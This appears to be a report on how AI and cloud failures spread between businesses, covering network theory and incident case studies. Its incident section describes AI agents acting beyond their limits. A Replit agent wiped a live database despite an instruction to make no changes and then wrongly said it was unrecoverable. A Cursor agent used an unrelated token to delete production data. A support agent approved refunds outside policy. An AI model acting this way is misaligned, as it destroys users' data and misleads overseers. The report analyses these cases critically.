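Where replacement is easy, a large shock does less damage than Hulten's rule predicts. Baqaee and Farhi note that replacement is usually easy among firms within one sector. On that reasoning, a failure at an AI vendor with good rivals should do less damage than the vendor's sales suggest, while a failure of AI services in general should do more. But a customer that needs two weeks to move to a rival has no replacement during a three-hour outage, so the outage affects that customer much as a failure of the whole sector would.

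Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, model the period before anyone can adjust. Prices, suppliers and production methods stay as they were. A supplier with a shortage gives every customer the same percentage less than usual, and each customer cuts its output to match its scarcest input. The same calculation then applies to that firm's customers, and so on until nothing changes. The total loss can be no larger than:

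cut in the input (%) × value of all final goods that depend on it

Elliott and Jackson use the example of computer chips, a market of about $500 billion that feeds into about $5 trillion of final goods. If chip production becomes 5% less productive, the long-run loss is about $25 billion, in line with Hulten's rule. If 5% of the chips fail to arrive, the short-run loss is about $250 billion. The gap is wider when the input is cheaper relative to the goods that need it. Elliott and Jackson quote Larry Summers, who made a similar point in 2013. He said there would hardly be an economy left without 80% of its electricity, even though some economists would explain that electricity is only 4% of the economy and so the loss couldn't be more than about 3%.

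The loss is smaller than the limit if some firms buy the same input from an unaffected supplier or make the same product in another way. Circular dependencies between firms can cancel out this reduction. Suppose a cloud company relies on a repair contractor whose scheduling system runs on that company's cloud. An outage then slows the contractor, which delays the repair and prolongs the outage.

Elliott and Jackson also find that the expected loss rises in proportion to the number of inputs, as long as each one rarely fails. For example, if a firm needs ten online services and each is down 0.1% of the time, the firm loses about 1% of its working year when the outages come at different times.

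### A chain of three firms

A hypothetical supply chain shows how much the short-run and long-run answers can differ. A software firm sells an AI scheduling service to a parts maker for $1,000 a day. The parts maker sells $50,000 of brake parts a day to a group of garages, which sells $200,000 of repairs a day to motorists. Assume the firms buy nothing else and pay their staff even when there is no work. If these three firms were the whole economy, GDP would be $200,000 a day and the software firm's Domar weight would be 0.5%.

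A fault stops the service for a day, and the software firm refunds the day's fee. By Hulten's rule, the loss is $1,000. But the parts maker can't run its machines without a schedule, and the garages can't finish repairs without parts, so motorists go without all $200,000 of repairs, an amplification of 200.

The table counts each firm's loss as only the value it would have added to what it bought. Adding up the three firms' lost sales would give $251,000 but count the parts twice and the software three times.

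| Case | Software firm | Parts maker | Garages | Total loss | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slack anywhere | $1,000 | $49,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 | 200 |
| Garages hold a day's stock of parts | $1,000 | $49,000 | $0 | $50,000 | 50 |
| Parts maker schedules by hand at 60% of normal output | $1,000 | $19,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | 80 |
| Firms make up three-quarters of the lost work later | $1,000 | $11,500 | $37,500 | $50,000 | 50 |
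| All three protections | $1,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $5,000 | 5 |

In the last case, the parts maker produces 60% of its usual output by hand, and the garages take the rest from stock. Over the next week, the parts maker replaces three-quarters of what the garages took. The remaining quarter, $5,000 of parts, is the only lasting loss. These figures leave out overtime and the cost of keeping stock, so the protections save less than they appear to.

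The software firm loses $1,000 in every case. Unless its contract makes it liable for more, it has little financial reason to care whether the amplification is 5 or 200. It may not know which it is, because the amplification depends on whether firms it doesn't deal with keep spare stock and can switch to paper.

Stock also runs out. If the garages have one day's parts and no other protection, a three-day outage costs $50,000 on the first day and $200,000 on each of the next two, or $450,000 in total. The amplification is 150, three times that of a one-day outage. A metastable failure can therefore do most of its damage after its trigger is gone.

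### How trouble travels between businesses

The chain above involves only one channel, missing inputs. A failure can also spread between firms through missing orders, late payments, wrong data and congestion at a substitute supplier. A wrong AI output can trigger any of these five channels while every system keeps running.

A failure at one firm can reach others by depriving them of an input. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that when access to certain frontier AI models ended abruptly, businesses that had built them into their production workflows stopped mid-task. Access was withdrawn in that case, but a malfunction that cut it off would affect customers in the same way. A wrong output can also deprive customers of an input without an outage. If a parts maker's AI inspector rejects a batch of good brake parts, garages go short just as they would if the maker's machines had stopped.

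When a software fault closes a garage, the garage stops ordering tyres and oil, so suppliers with no connection to the software lose sales too. The harm can then spread from those suppliers to their other customers. In November 2008, as Acemoglu and colleagues recount, Ford's chief executive asked the US Senate to help his rivals, General Motors and Chrysler, because the three companies shared so many suppliers and dealers that the collapse of either rival could severely disrupt Ford's production within days, if not hours. An AI forecasting model could cause a smaller disruption by wrongly predicting a fall in demand. The parts maker would receive a small order and might send staff home, with no way of knowing that the garages were as busy as ever.

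*Late payment.* Suppose the garages use an AI invoice checker that wrongly flags every invoice from the parts maker. Parts keep arriving, and the garages will eventually pay. But if the parts maker has $300,000 in the bank and spends $40,000 a day, it runs out of money on the eighth day. If it can't borrow, it may close, and the delay becomes a permanent loss. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) proves that Hulten's rule generally fails when firms have costly debts and only partial information about shocks. Even a sector with a small Domar weight can then do significant harm. This supports the idea that a cash shortage can make small suppliers matter, though the paper models debts across whole sectors rather than late invoices.

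*Wrong data.* Wrong data can cause losses without an interruption at any stage. Suppose the scheduling service mislabels 2% of the brake parts, so garages get some for the wrong car. If each one spoils a repair and the firms take 30 days to trace the cause, $120,000 of repairs go wrong. That is more than twice the loss from a one-day outage when the garages held stock. Stock doesn't help here and may increase the loss, because a mislabelled part can sit on a shelf for weeks before anyone tries to fit it. The software firm still collects its usual fee, so there is no loss at the origin. This makes the amplification infinite, so the dollar figure is more useful.

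The production-network models above don't account for wrong data. They track how much each firm can deliver, and a wrong label doesn't change that quantity.

When one provider fails, its customers can overload the provider they switch to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, reports that three companies supply roughly 60% of the cloud services that AI agents run on. It also reports that most application developers keep backups with more than one provider, so a failure in one provider's models would not stop every application at once. But the backups can fully replace the failed provider only if the other providers have enough spare capacity. In the earlier failover example, the remaining provider faced demand equal to 120% of its capacity. If it shares the shortage equally, every customer gets about 83% of what it needs, so its original customers lose about 17%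 of their service even though their own supplier never failed.

The loss would be smaller if the least valuable sixth of the work waited. Elliott and Jackson expect rising prices to sort customers this way, but only in the "medium run", after prices have had time to move. A wrong output can also cause congestion, as in the invented story of software that sent New York's ambulances to a few hospitals.

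### Hours instead of months

Most of this theory describes disruptions longer than the cloud failures in the previous section, which typically lasted hours. Baqaee and Farhi calibrate their model to shocks over one year and over four years. Elliott and Jackson assume, for simplicity, that the shock is permanent or that nobody expects it to end.

A short disruption gives customers less time to find a replacement, which raises the damage per hour. But many customers can wait until it ends, which may prevent most of the damage. The models capture the difficulty of finding a replacement much better than the ability to wait.

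Scaling down one of Elliott and Jackson's examples gives an upper limit on the loss from a short outage. If a pandemic shuts down an input for a quarter of the year, the economy loses up to a quarter of the year's output of everything that depends on it. By the same reasoning, a four-hour outage, which is 0.2% of a 2,000-hour working year, loses up to 0.2% of the year's dependent output. If the goods that depend on the service make up a tenth of GDP, the loss is at most 0.02% of annual GDP, or $6 billion in a $30 trillion economy. A loss of that size would be hard to see in annual growth figures, so anyone looking for spillovers from outages will probably have to look at individual firms.

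That limit assumes that nobody catches up. Catching up takes a customer who will wait and a supplier with spare capacity. A motorist may accept a repair on Thursday instead of Tuesday, but a restaurant can't sell last night's empty tables. As for capacity, let *u* be the fraction that a firm normally uses. After an outage:

hours to clear the backlog = outage hours × u ÷ (1 − u)

A garage that normally runs at 80% of capacity clears the backlog from a four-hour outage in 16 working hours, or two days. At 95%, it needs 76 working hours, or more than nine days. Customers who would wait two days may not wait nine, so the busiest firms could lose the most from the same outage. Managers still have good reasons to cut unused capacity, which looks like waste in an ordinary week.

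Wrong data is harder to recover from than an outage because someone has to find and undo the bad work before redoing it. So a model of deferral that works well for outages could badly underestimate the cost of a silent failure.

### Applying the theory to AI suppliers

Recent work on AI and cloud suppliers comes mostly from finance and insurance. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on British financial regulation, argues that when a sector builds on a few external models, it acquires a dependency that individual firms can neither see nor reduce with their own controls. This is close to the hub argument, but the paper doesn't estimate lost output. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) models how trouble at an AI vendor could spread through banks, but it uses synthetic data and assumes the trouble starts with an attack. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) is about calibrating stress scenarios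 for insurers.

Diem and colleagues (2022), whom Elliott and Jackson cite, used Hungarian value-added tax records to estimate how much output the economy would lose in the short run if a given firm failed, and found large effects. Their study was not about AI, but researchers could in principle do the same for firms that sell AI services.

Tax records show what a customer paid, so the link that stopped everything in the three-firm chain would appear only as a $1,000 invoice. A free model would leave no invoice at all. Researchers would also have to find out whether each customer could carry on without the service, and for how long. Many customers may not know this until the service stops.

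## Incident reports: faulty models and AI agents inside businesses

Many businesses learned from an outage on 18 November 2025 that their websites depended on a small file that Cloudflare rewrote every five minutes. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and speeding up delivery. That evening, Cloudflare (2025) published a post-incident report explaining what failed, why, and how the company restored service. The report is detailed enough to trace the fault from a database to a shopper's screen.

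### Cloudflare: a list that grew too long

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program), and customers use the scores to decide what to block. The model needs a file listing its features, the traits of a request it uses to make predictions. Bots change tactics quickly, so Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

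At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind that file to let users see details of some underlying tables. The change worked as intended. But the query that built the file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying a database, so it now returned the same columns from more than one place and listed the duplicates as extra features.

The software that ran the model accepted at most 200 features, because it reserved memory for them in advance. The model used about 60, so the limit looked generous, but the new file exceeded it. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled. Twice 60 is only 120, so the list must have grown by more than that or started with more entries than the model used. Cloudflare does not explain the gap.)

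No check stopped the file before it was sent out. The code could not continue when a list was too long, and Cloudflare checked files from its own systems less strictly than files from customers. The loose query and the hard limit were existing defects that caused no failure until the permissions changed.

The effect on visitors depended on the website's proxy, the software that receives requests on its behalf. Cloudflare was moving customers from an older proxy to a newer one, and both received the bad file. The newer proxy crashed and returned error pages. The older one kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away large numbers of real people. Customers on the older proxy whose rules ignored the score noticed nothing.

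The same file caused an obvious failure in one proxy and a less visible one in the other at the same time, because each proxy's code handled the file differently. On the older proxy, the fault harmed only customers who used bot scores, but they may have taken longer to understand the problem, because a shop that blocks its own buyers may see only a drop in orders. Cloudflare doesn't say how many customers were in each group, so outsiders can't tell which failure cost more.

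An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline. Diagnosis took another two hours, partly because the symptoms looked like an attack. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network received a file every five minutes, which could be good or bad, so it kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error.

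Then, by coincidence, Cloudflare's status page went down too. Cloudflare hosts that page entirely outside its own network, so some engineers thought an attacker might be targeting both. The company had also recently seen a series of very large denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it can't respond, and staff worried in the incident chat that this was another one.

By 13:37 the team was confident that the file was the trigger, and by 14:30 a correct version was running across the network. People had noticed the failure within minutes but did not know what to change, so diagnosis delayed the fix far more than detection did.

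The failure also took down Turnstile, a Cloudflare tool that checks whether a visitor is human. Cloudflare's login page relied on Turnstile, so customers without an open session couldn't log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings. After the correct file arrived, backlogged and repeated login attempts overloaded the dashboard again until about 15:30. This resembles the retry loop in metastable failures, though here extra capacity ended it within an hour. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

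Outside monitoring partly confirms the account. ThousandEyes (2025), which tracks internet outages, saw failures begin at about 11:30 and found server errors rather than broken network connections, but it took the root cause from Cloudflare's own review. CyberInsider (2025) reported that the outage disrupted thousands of websites and services, including the social network X.

These accounts include no figure for the loss, and some costs may have come later. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected companies, such as who had approved emergency routing changes and whether staff had opened new vendor accounts that would remain open after the outage.

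AI played a minor part in this outage. The bot detector needed fresh features so often that Cloudflare had built a fast way to send them to every machine, and the bad file spread the same way. The model's predictions did not start the outage, and an ordinary list with the same limit could also have crashed the proxy.

### Predictions with money behind them

Zillow, an American property website, predicted home prices incorrectly. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them, so to make an offer it had to forecast what the home would sell for several months later.

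In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes, up from 3,805 in the second, according to its letters to shareholders. It had paid more for many of them than it expected to get back, so it wrote down the value of its unsold homes by $304 million. In November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. That segment lost about $881 million over the year.

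Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. That explanation emphasises the model's errors, but management decided how many homes to buy. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter. If Zillow had kept buying at the second quarter's pace with the same error per home, it would have lost about $120 million. By this rough estimate, the faster buying accounts for about 60% of the write-down.

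The two causes are hard to separate further. A buyer who wants many homes quickly has to make generous offers, and owners are most likely to accept the offers that are too high. Shareholders who later sued Zillow alleged that managers had raised the algorithm's prices to buy more homes. Zillow had also stopped signing new purchases in October because it couldn't inspect and renovate homes fast enough, and each week of delay made the original forecast less useful.

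Opendoor, a larger rival, reported no comparable write-down in that quarter, although it was buying in many of the same cities. This suggests that Zillow's own model or choices were at fault, rather than the market. But Opendoor lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, when home prices began to fall, so the business was probably risky even with a better model. AI contributed to Zillow's loss, which was large because the company let one set of forecasts guide thousands of purchases. Most of the errors were in the same direction, so they did not average out as Zillow bought more homes.

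Some of the money Zillow lost went to owners who sold for more than their homes were worth, so the economy as a whole lost less than Zillow did.

The technical fault was clearer at Unity, which makes software for building video games and sells advertising inside mobile games. Its Audience Pinpointer model predicted which players were likely to respond to an advertisement. In its results for the first quarter of 2022, Unity disclosed a fault that had made the tool less accurate. Bad data from a large customer had also spoiled part of the tool's training data. The company estimated the damage at about $110 million for the year, including lost revenue, the work of rebuilding the models and the delay to new features. Its shares fell by more than a third the next day.

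Games kept showing advertisements, but to players who were less likely to want the product. AI was a cause of the loss because Unity was selling predictions and the predictions got worse. The $110 million is management's own estimate. Apple's privacy rules had recently made targeting harder for every advertising company, and only Unity had the data to separate their effect from that of its own fault. The estimate also leaves out what advertisers lost and what rivals gained when advertisers moved their budgets.

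A third case is much weaker as evidence. An AI system at a drinks manufacturer failed to recognise new holiday labels, treated them as a sign of an error and kept triggering new production runs, leaving the company with hundreds of thousands of extra cans. The story comes from John Bruggeman, chief information security officer at the technology firm CBTS, and CNBC reported it in March 2026. *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news article by Știrile ProTV relaying the CNBC report, names no company and gives no date or cost.

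It is plausible that the system misread unusual input and that nobody had set a limit on repeat orders. But one adviser's anecdote about an unnamed client is weak evidence, and the size of the loss is unclear. If a can costs 20 cents to make and fill, 300,000 of them cost $60,000, a small loss for a large manufacturer.

The same article describes a case IBM discovered, in which a customer-service agent began approving refunds outside company policy. Customers who got refunds left good reviews, and the agent started optimizing for reviews instead of following the policy. This was a specification failure that cost the company money, though again the article gives no amount.

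### Agents with permission to delete

A wrong forecast costs money only after a person or another program acts on it, but an AI agent can take the harmful action itself within seconds.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it ran commands that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin posted about the incident as it happened.

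His instruction was only text, and the agent still had access to change the live database. The agent also told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and agreed that such a deletion should never have been possible. The known damage was limited to Lemkin's own project.

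PocketOS is a small company that sells software for car-rental firms, which relied on its data every day for bookings, payments and vehicle records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that data on Friday 24 April 2026.

Crane had the agent working in a staging environment, a copy of the product for testing. It ran into a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found the access token it needed, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane had stored the token there for managing web addresses, but it worked for every operation on the account. With one command, the agent deleted the volume that held the live database in nine seconds, apparently along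 with its backups.

Railway's web dashboard would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours. Commands sent directly by a program skipped that delay and required no confirmation, so the token was the only barrier.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them because three months of bookings had disappeared. Crane restored an old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. The rental firms had not chosen the agent, the token or the host, and Crane writes that some of them could not operate without PocketOS. The failure cascaded from a deleted volume to a software company and then to the rental counters. The software was embedded at every firm that had no other list of its bookings.

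Two days later, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Anyone who wrote up the case on Saturday would have recorded a permanent loss of three months' data, when the actual loss was a weekend of disruption and emergency work. Crane gives neither a sum nor the number of firms affected.

Crane and Railway disagree about the causes. Crane writes that every Railway token has full permissions and that Railway kept its backups on the same volume as the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already create tokens with fewer permissions, though he admits that the process did not make the right choice obvious. He adds that Railway kept disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made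 the ordinary backups look unavailable. Both men work for companies with customers to reassure, and Crane had contacted lawyers. Still, they agree that the agent found the token, that nobody asked it to delete anything, and that Railway's system carried out the command immediately.

Much of the press interest came from what Crane calls the agent's confession. He asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it produced a list of the ways it had broken its rules, including guessing that the deletion would affect only the test environment. That account may be correct, but a language model can write a convincing explanation of its conduct whether or not the explanation is true, so the logged command is much better evidence of what happened.

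### User error or AI error

Amazon denies that AI caused a similar deletion. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had let its coding agent Kiro change a live system the previous December. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment". Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, was interrupted for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that Amazon never released its internal report.

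Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It called the event extremely limited, saying that it affected one service in one of the company's 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also said the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident was entirely false. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise.

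The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon doesn't deny in its published reply that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's account is consistent with engineers having given Kiro too much access. Wrong permissions explain why the deletion could go through, but not why anything tried to delete a live environment. If the deletion required both the wrong permissions and the attempt, then both the AI and the person who set up the role contributed.

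Amazon's claim that a person could have done the same is believable, because something very similar happened at Railway. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong storage volume, and with it a live database, using the same command the agent later used. The post mentions no AI. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

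The two Railway cases still differ in an important way, because the customer meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, while the agent's task didn't call for deleting anything. Access controls that rely on users being sensible will fail more often if agents attempt deletions that no engineer would consider. Finding out whether they do would require the number of harmful commands per thousand hours of work for both agents and engineers, which none of these companies has published.

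The same argument arose again in March over a much bigger service, Amazon's retail website. Fortune (2026) reported that the site had suffered four high-severity incidents in one week. The worst, on a Thursday, left shoppers unable to check out, view their account information or see prices for six hours. Amazon devoted a weekly technology meeting to reviewing what had gone wrong.

The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for that meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed several contributing factors, including "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. Fortune, following the Financial Times's report, reported that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion alone proves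 little, because a writer might delete such a line for being either wrong or embarrassing.

Amazon again published a correction. It wrote that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and it attributed that one to a user error that its systems had let spread further than they should have, a cause it called "unrelated to AI". According to Wharton's commentary *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon's position was that an engineer had made the error by acting on inaccurate advice, and that AI had not written faulty code. Fortune reported that the advice came from an AI agent.

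If that account is right, "unrelated to AI" is hard to defend, because an engineer followed an agent's wrong advice and weak controls let the damage spread. Under this report's definitions, the advice was the original fault and AI contributed. Amazon has a stronger case for denying that AI-written code caused the whole series, since the leaked note described a trend with several factors and the quoted passages don't link AI to any particular outage. The six-hour failure may have had nothing to do with AI.

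Incident databases handle such disputes differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* reports both sides of the Kiro case and marks the contested parts as allegations. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) treats the retail case as settled. Its software-generated summary attributes the disruption, which affected millions of users, to inadequate review of AI-generated code. Counting entries in the two databases would give a contested case the same weight as Replit's, where the company accepted the blame.

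### What a case report can establish

The eight main cases differ in who told the story and whether anyone published a loss.

| Case | Part played by AI | Who gave the main account | Published loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Minor contributor | The firm | None |
| Zillow, 2021 | Contributor, along with rapid buying | The firm, to its investors | $304 million write-down |
| Unity, 2022 | Cause, after bad data | The firm, to its investors | About $110 million |
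| Drinks maker | Cause, if the story is accurate | An outside adviser | None |
| Replit, 2025 | Cause | The customer; the firm agreed | None |
| AWS Cost Explorer, 2025 | Disputed; probably a contributor | Unnamed sources; the firm replied | None |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Cause, along with weak access controls | The customer; the host replied | None |
| Amazon retail, 2026 | Disputed; contributor to one incident at most, by Amazon's account | A leaked note; the firm replied | None |

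Only Zillow and Unity, which both had to explain a large loss to shareholders, put a figure on the damage, and those figures mostly cover their own losses. Much of the harm from the Cloudflare and PocketOS incidents fell on other businesses, and no one was required to add it up, so the cases that spread furthest have no total. None of the eight cases includes enough information to calculate amplification.

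Case reports are much better at showing how a failure happened. Cloudflare's timeline alone is enough to show that an ordinary permission change can reach a machine-learning system and stop websites within half an hour. It also records the five-minute pattern that made engineers suspect an attack, which no survey would have revealed. A good report also shows where a small change would have stopped the failure, such as restricting a token to managing web addresses.

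Within about ten months, AI agents deleted live data or environments at Replit, PocketOS and, reportedly, AWS. These incidents don't show how often agents cause such damage. Three deletions would be alarming in 3,000 sessions with live access but reassuring in three billion, and public reports don't count the sessions in which an agent worked without trouble or someone stopped it in time.

The cases that become public are also unusual, and a reader who follows only the news would conclude that only agents delete databases. Abdelwahab could assume that his readers had already seen Crane's story on social media, and PocketOS had its data back within days. The customer who made the same mistake by hand got an answer in a support forum, and the thread closed automatically with no sign of a recovery.

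Firms that write their own accounts know the most about what happened, but they also choose what to include. Cloudflare had good reason to be frank, because thousands of websites had already noticed its failure and engineers at other companies could check whether its explanation made sense. Amazon had less reason to be frank about an internal tool at a service whose customers, by its own account, never complained. Amazon also sells that tool, so blaming "user error" protects the product. Similarly, blaming unpredictable prices reflected better on Zillow's managers than saying the company had bought too many homes. The firms' critics have interests too, since a newspaper gains readers from a story about a rogue AI and a customer in a dispute gains from blaming the supplier.

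An account is more credible when it includes facts that reflect badly on its author. Abdelwahab admitted that Railway's own process steered customers towards tokens with too much access, and Cloudflare admitted that its engineers had spent time investigating an attack that didn't exist. However, Cloudflare timed its own recovery to the minute but didn't estimate what the outage cost its customers, which it may not have known.

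## The November 2026 outages and what AI had to do with them

Between 12 and 18 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed, American air traffic control stopped most departures nationwide, and customers of several large banks had trouble reaching their money. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the US government, had trouble with its classified network. Politicians and journalists looked for a common cause, and many suspected AI. AI could have contributed to one of these failures but not the others, so each case needs its own evidence.

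### Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 includes Outlook for email, Teams for meetings and chat, and other office software. Many of these services sit behind a networking gateway, a large group of servers that receives users' requests and passes them on. Microsoft has two of these gateways, built differently, so that services can switch from one to the other when something goes wrong. ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) quotes this from the company's preliminary report.

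Charles Lamanna, an executive vice president at Microsoft, said in a post on X that three conditions combined to cause the outage, according to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*.

The oldest was a latent defect in a fix that Microsoft began installing on its gateway servers in July. The defect was lock contention, which iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* describes as many tasks queuing for the same resource and work stalling while they wait. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft's labs had mostly tested on weaker ones. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

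About 15 hours before the outage, Teams moved from its usual gateway to the one that also served Exchange Online, the system behind Outlook's email. Lamanna called such moves normal, but this one added load and changed the mix of requests. An unrelated problem from the previous day had also taken nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service.

On Thursday 12 November, American traffic reached its daily peak and servers began to stop responding, much as in the earlier example of 100 servers. Microsoft's traffic management redirected users from those servers to healthy ones. Redirecting users usually keeps a small fault from interrupting the service, but this time the extra traffic made the healthy servers more likely to trigger the same defect. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive.

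The gateway consists of thousands of separate units across several regions, and isolation between them should have kept the trouble local. Lamanna wrote that the isolation failed because of a "separate issue", which he did not describe. That is a serious gap in his account, because the failed isolation let the trouble spread worldwide.

The outage lasted nearly 20 hours according to ABP Live, and nearly 24 according to Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*. The figures may differ because they cover different services. Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps recovered early because they could be moved off the faulty gateway, but Exchange Online had to stay on it, so email users waited longest.

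Recovery was slow mainly because waiting requests overloaded each server as soon as it came back, and it stopped responding again. The outage began at the American peak and lasted 20 hours, so it continued through the whole American night, when far fewer people there send email. Ordinary demand therefore can't explain its length, and the backlog probably kept the servers overloaded, as in a metastable failure. The outage lasted about twice as long as the top of the 4-to-10-hour range that Huang and colleagues found most common.

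Microsoft's usual remedies were not suited to this failure either. Its automated recovery was not designed for such a broad problem. Engineers can normally switch off a faulty new change or return to the previous version quickly, but their usual tools could not do this for a change that was several months old. They had to write an update that restored the earlier code. They then took large blocks of servers out of service, sometimes more than half a region, applied the update and restarted them. Working in large blocks may also have helped because a single returning server would have had to handle the queue almost alone.

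The harm reached firms that had never heard of the gateway. The Indian airlines IndiGo, Air India and Akasa Air reported problems with their email customer support, and Air India temporarily rerouted its email. Indian financial firms and businesses in the United Arab Emirates were also disrupted. Much office email can wait a day, but passengers asking about a flight that night needed a reply before it left.

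AI was among the casualties. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, lists Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, among the services that users could not reach.

On the public evidence, AI did not contribute to this outage. Gulf News reports that Microsoft confirmed a technical incident and ruled out both a cyberattack and an incident involving AI agents. That does not rule out every role for AI, since an engineer could have used an AI coding tool to write the July fix, but there is no evidence that anyone did. The fix does not look rushed either, since Microsoft installed it gradually over several weeks after it had passed the standard tests.

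### The ground stop

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, ordered a nationwide ground stop, which bars aircraft from taking off. It was only the third in 25 years and the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).

The trouble began in the telecommunications network that carries radar data and radio signals to controllers. The defence contractor L3Harris, which owns the network and has operated it since 2002, was replacing copper lines with optical fibre. This required new devices to translate between the older and newer parts. Juniper Networks, a subsidiary of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), makes the devices. They were replacing Cisco routers built in 2001, which the FAA had meant to replace in 2006, as The Korea Times' *US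 probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) reports.

The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave the fullest account of the cause at a House hearing on 1 December, quoted at length in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. An L3Harris technician had tried to install one of the devices at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and given up. He returned on 13 November and again had difficulty. He did not know that a fault in the main fibre line was keeping the device from configuring itself properly. Bedford said that the technician eventually "forced it through", and the device then sent a flood of messages over the backup copper line.

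The flood of about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second was modest by modern standards, but it made the network's old equipment unstable. According to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*, a device that L3Harris had installed in Amarillo, Texas, three weeks earlier also began flooding the network when the one in El Dorado came on. Signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude, and at several facilities that handle aircraft near airports. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

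The FAA never lost all its radar or radio. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and all of them landed safely. Officials stopped departures because controllers could no longer rely on the signals, so much of the economic loss came from a safety measure that worked. A similar fault cost much less in 2009, when an outage delayed 820 flights. Hanson (2026) writes in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the Transportation Department's inspector general traced that outage to a router that a technician from Harris, L3Harris's predecessor, had misconfigured.

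Officials have pointed out that the same devices were installed in the network at least 68 times without trouble, but that record doesn't rule out a serious risk. If each installation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a flood, there would still be a 93% chance of completing 68 without one. L3Harris expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, and at that rate the full programme would cause three or four floods on average.

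#### Three accounts of one device

The companies and the government describe the cause differently:

- **L3Harris** blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. It said it had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change.
- **HPE** replied that its device had worked as the installer configured it, and that nobody had asked it for new software. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, said that the device was not even a router but a platform for converting one kind of signal to another, as The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports.
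- **The Transportation Department**, which oversees the FAA, blamed L3Harris. Its secretary, Sean Duffy, told a Senate hearing on 2 December that the contractor had set up the device so that messages circulated in a loop. He called this "our vendor's error" and said the device itself was sound, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

These accounts can largely be reconciled. A device can do exactly what its settings require and still be incompatible with a router from 2001 because of those settings. The disagreement about the software request may also have an innocent explanation. L3Harris did not name the manufacturer it had asked, and Cisco, which made the older routers, has not commented.

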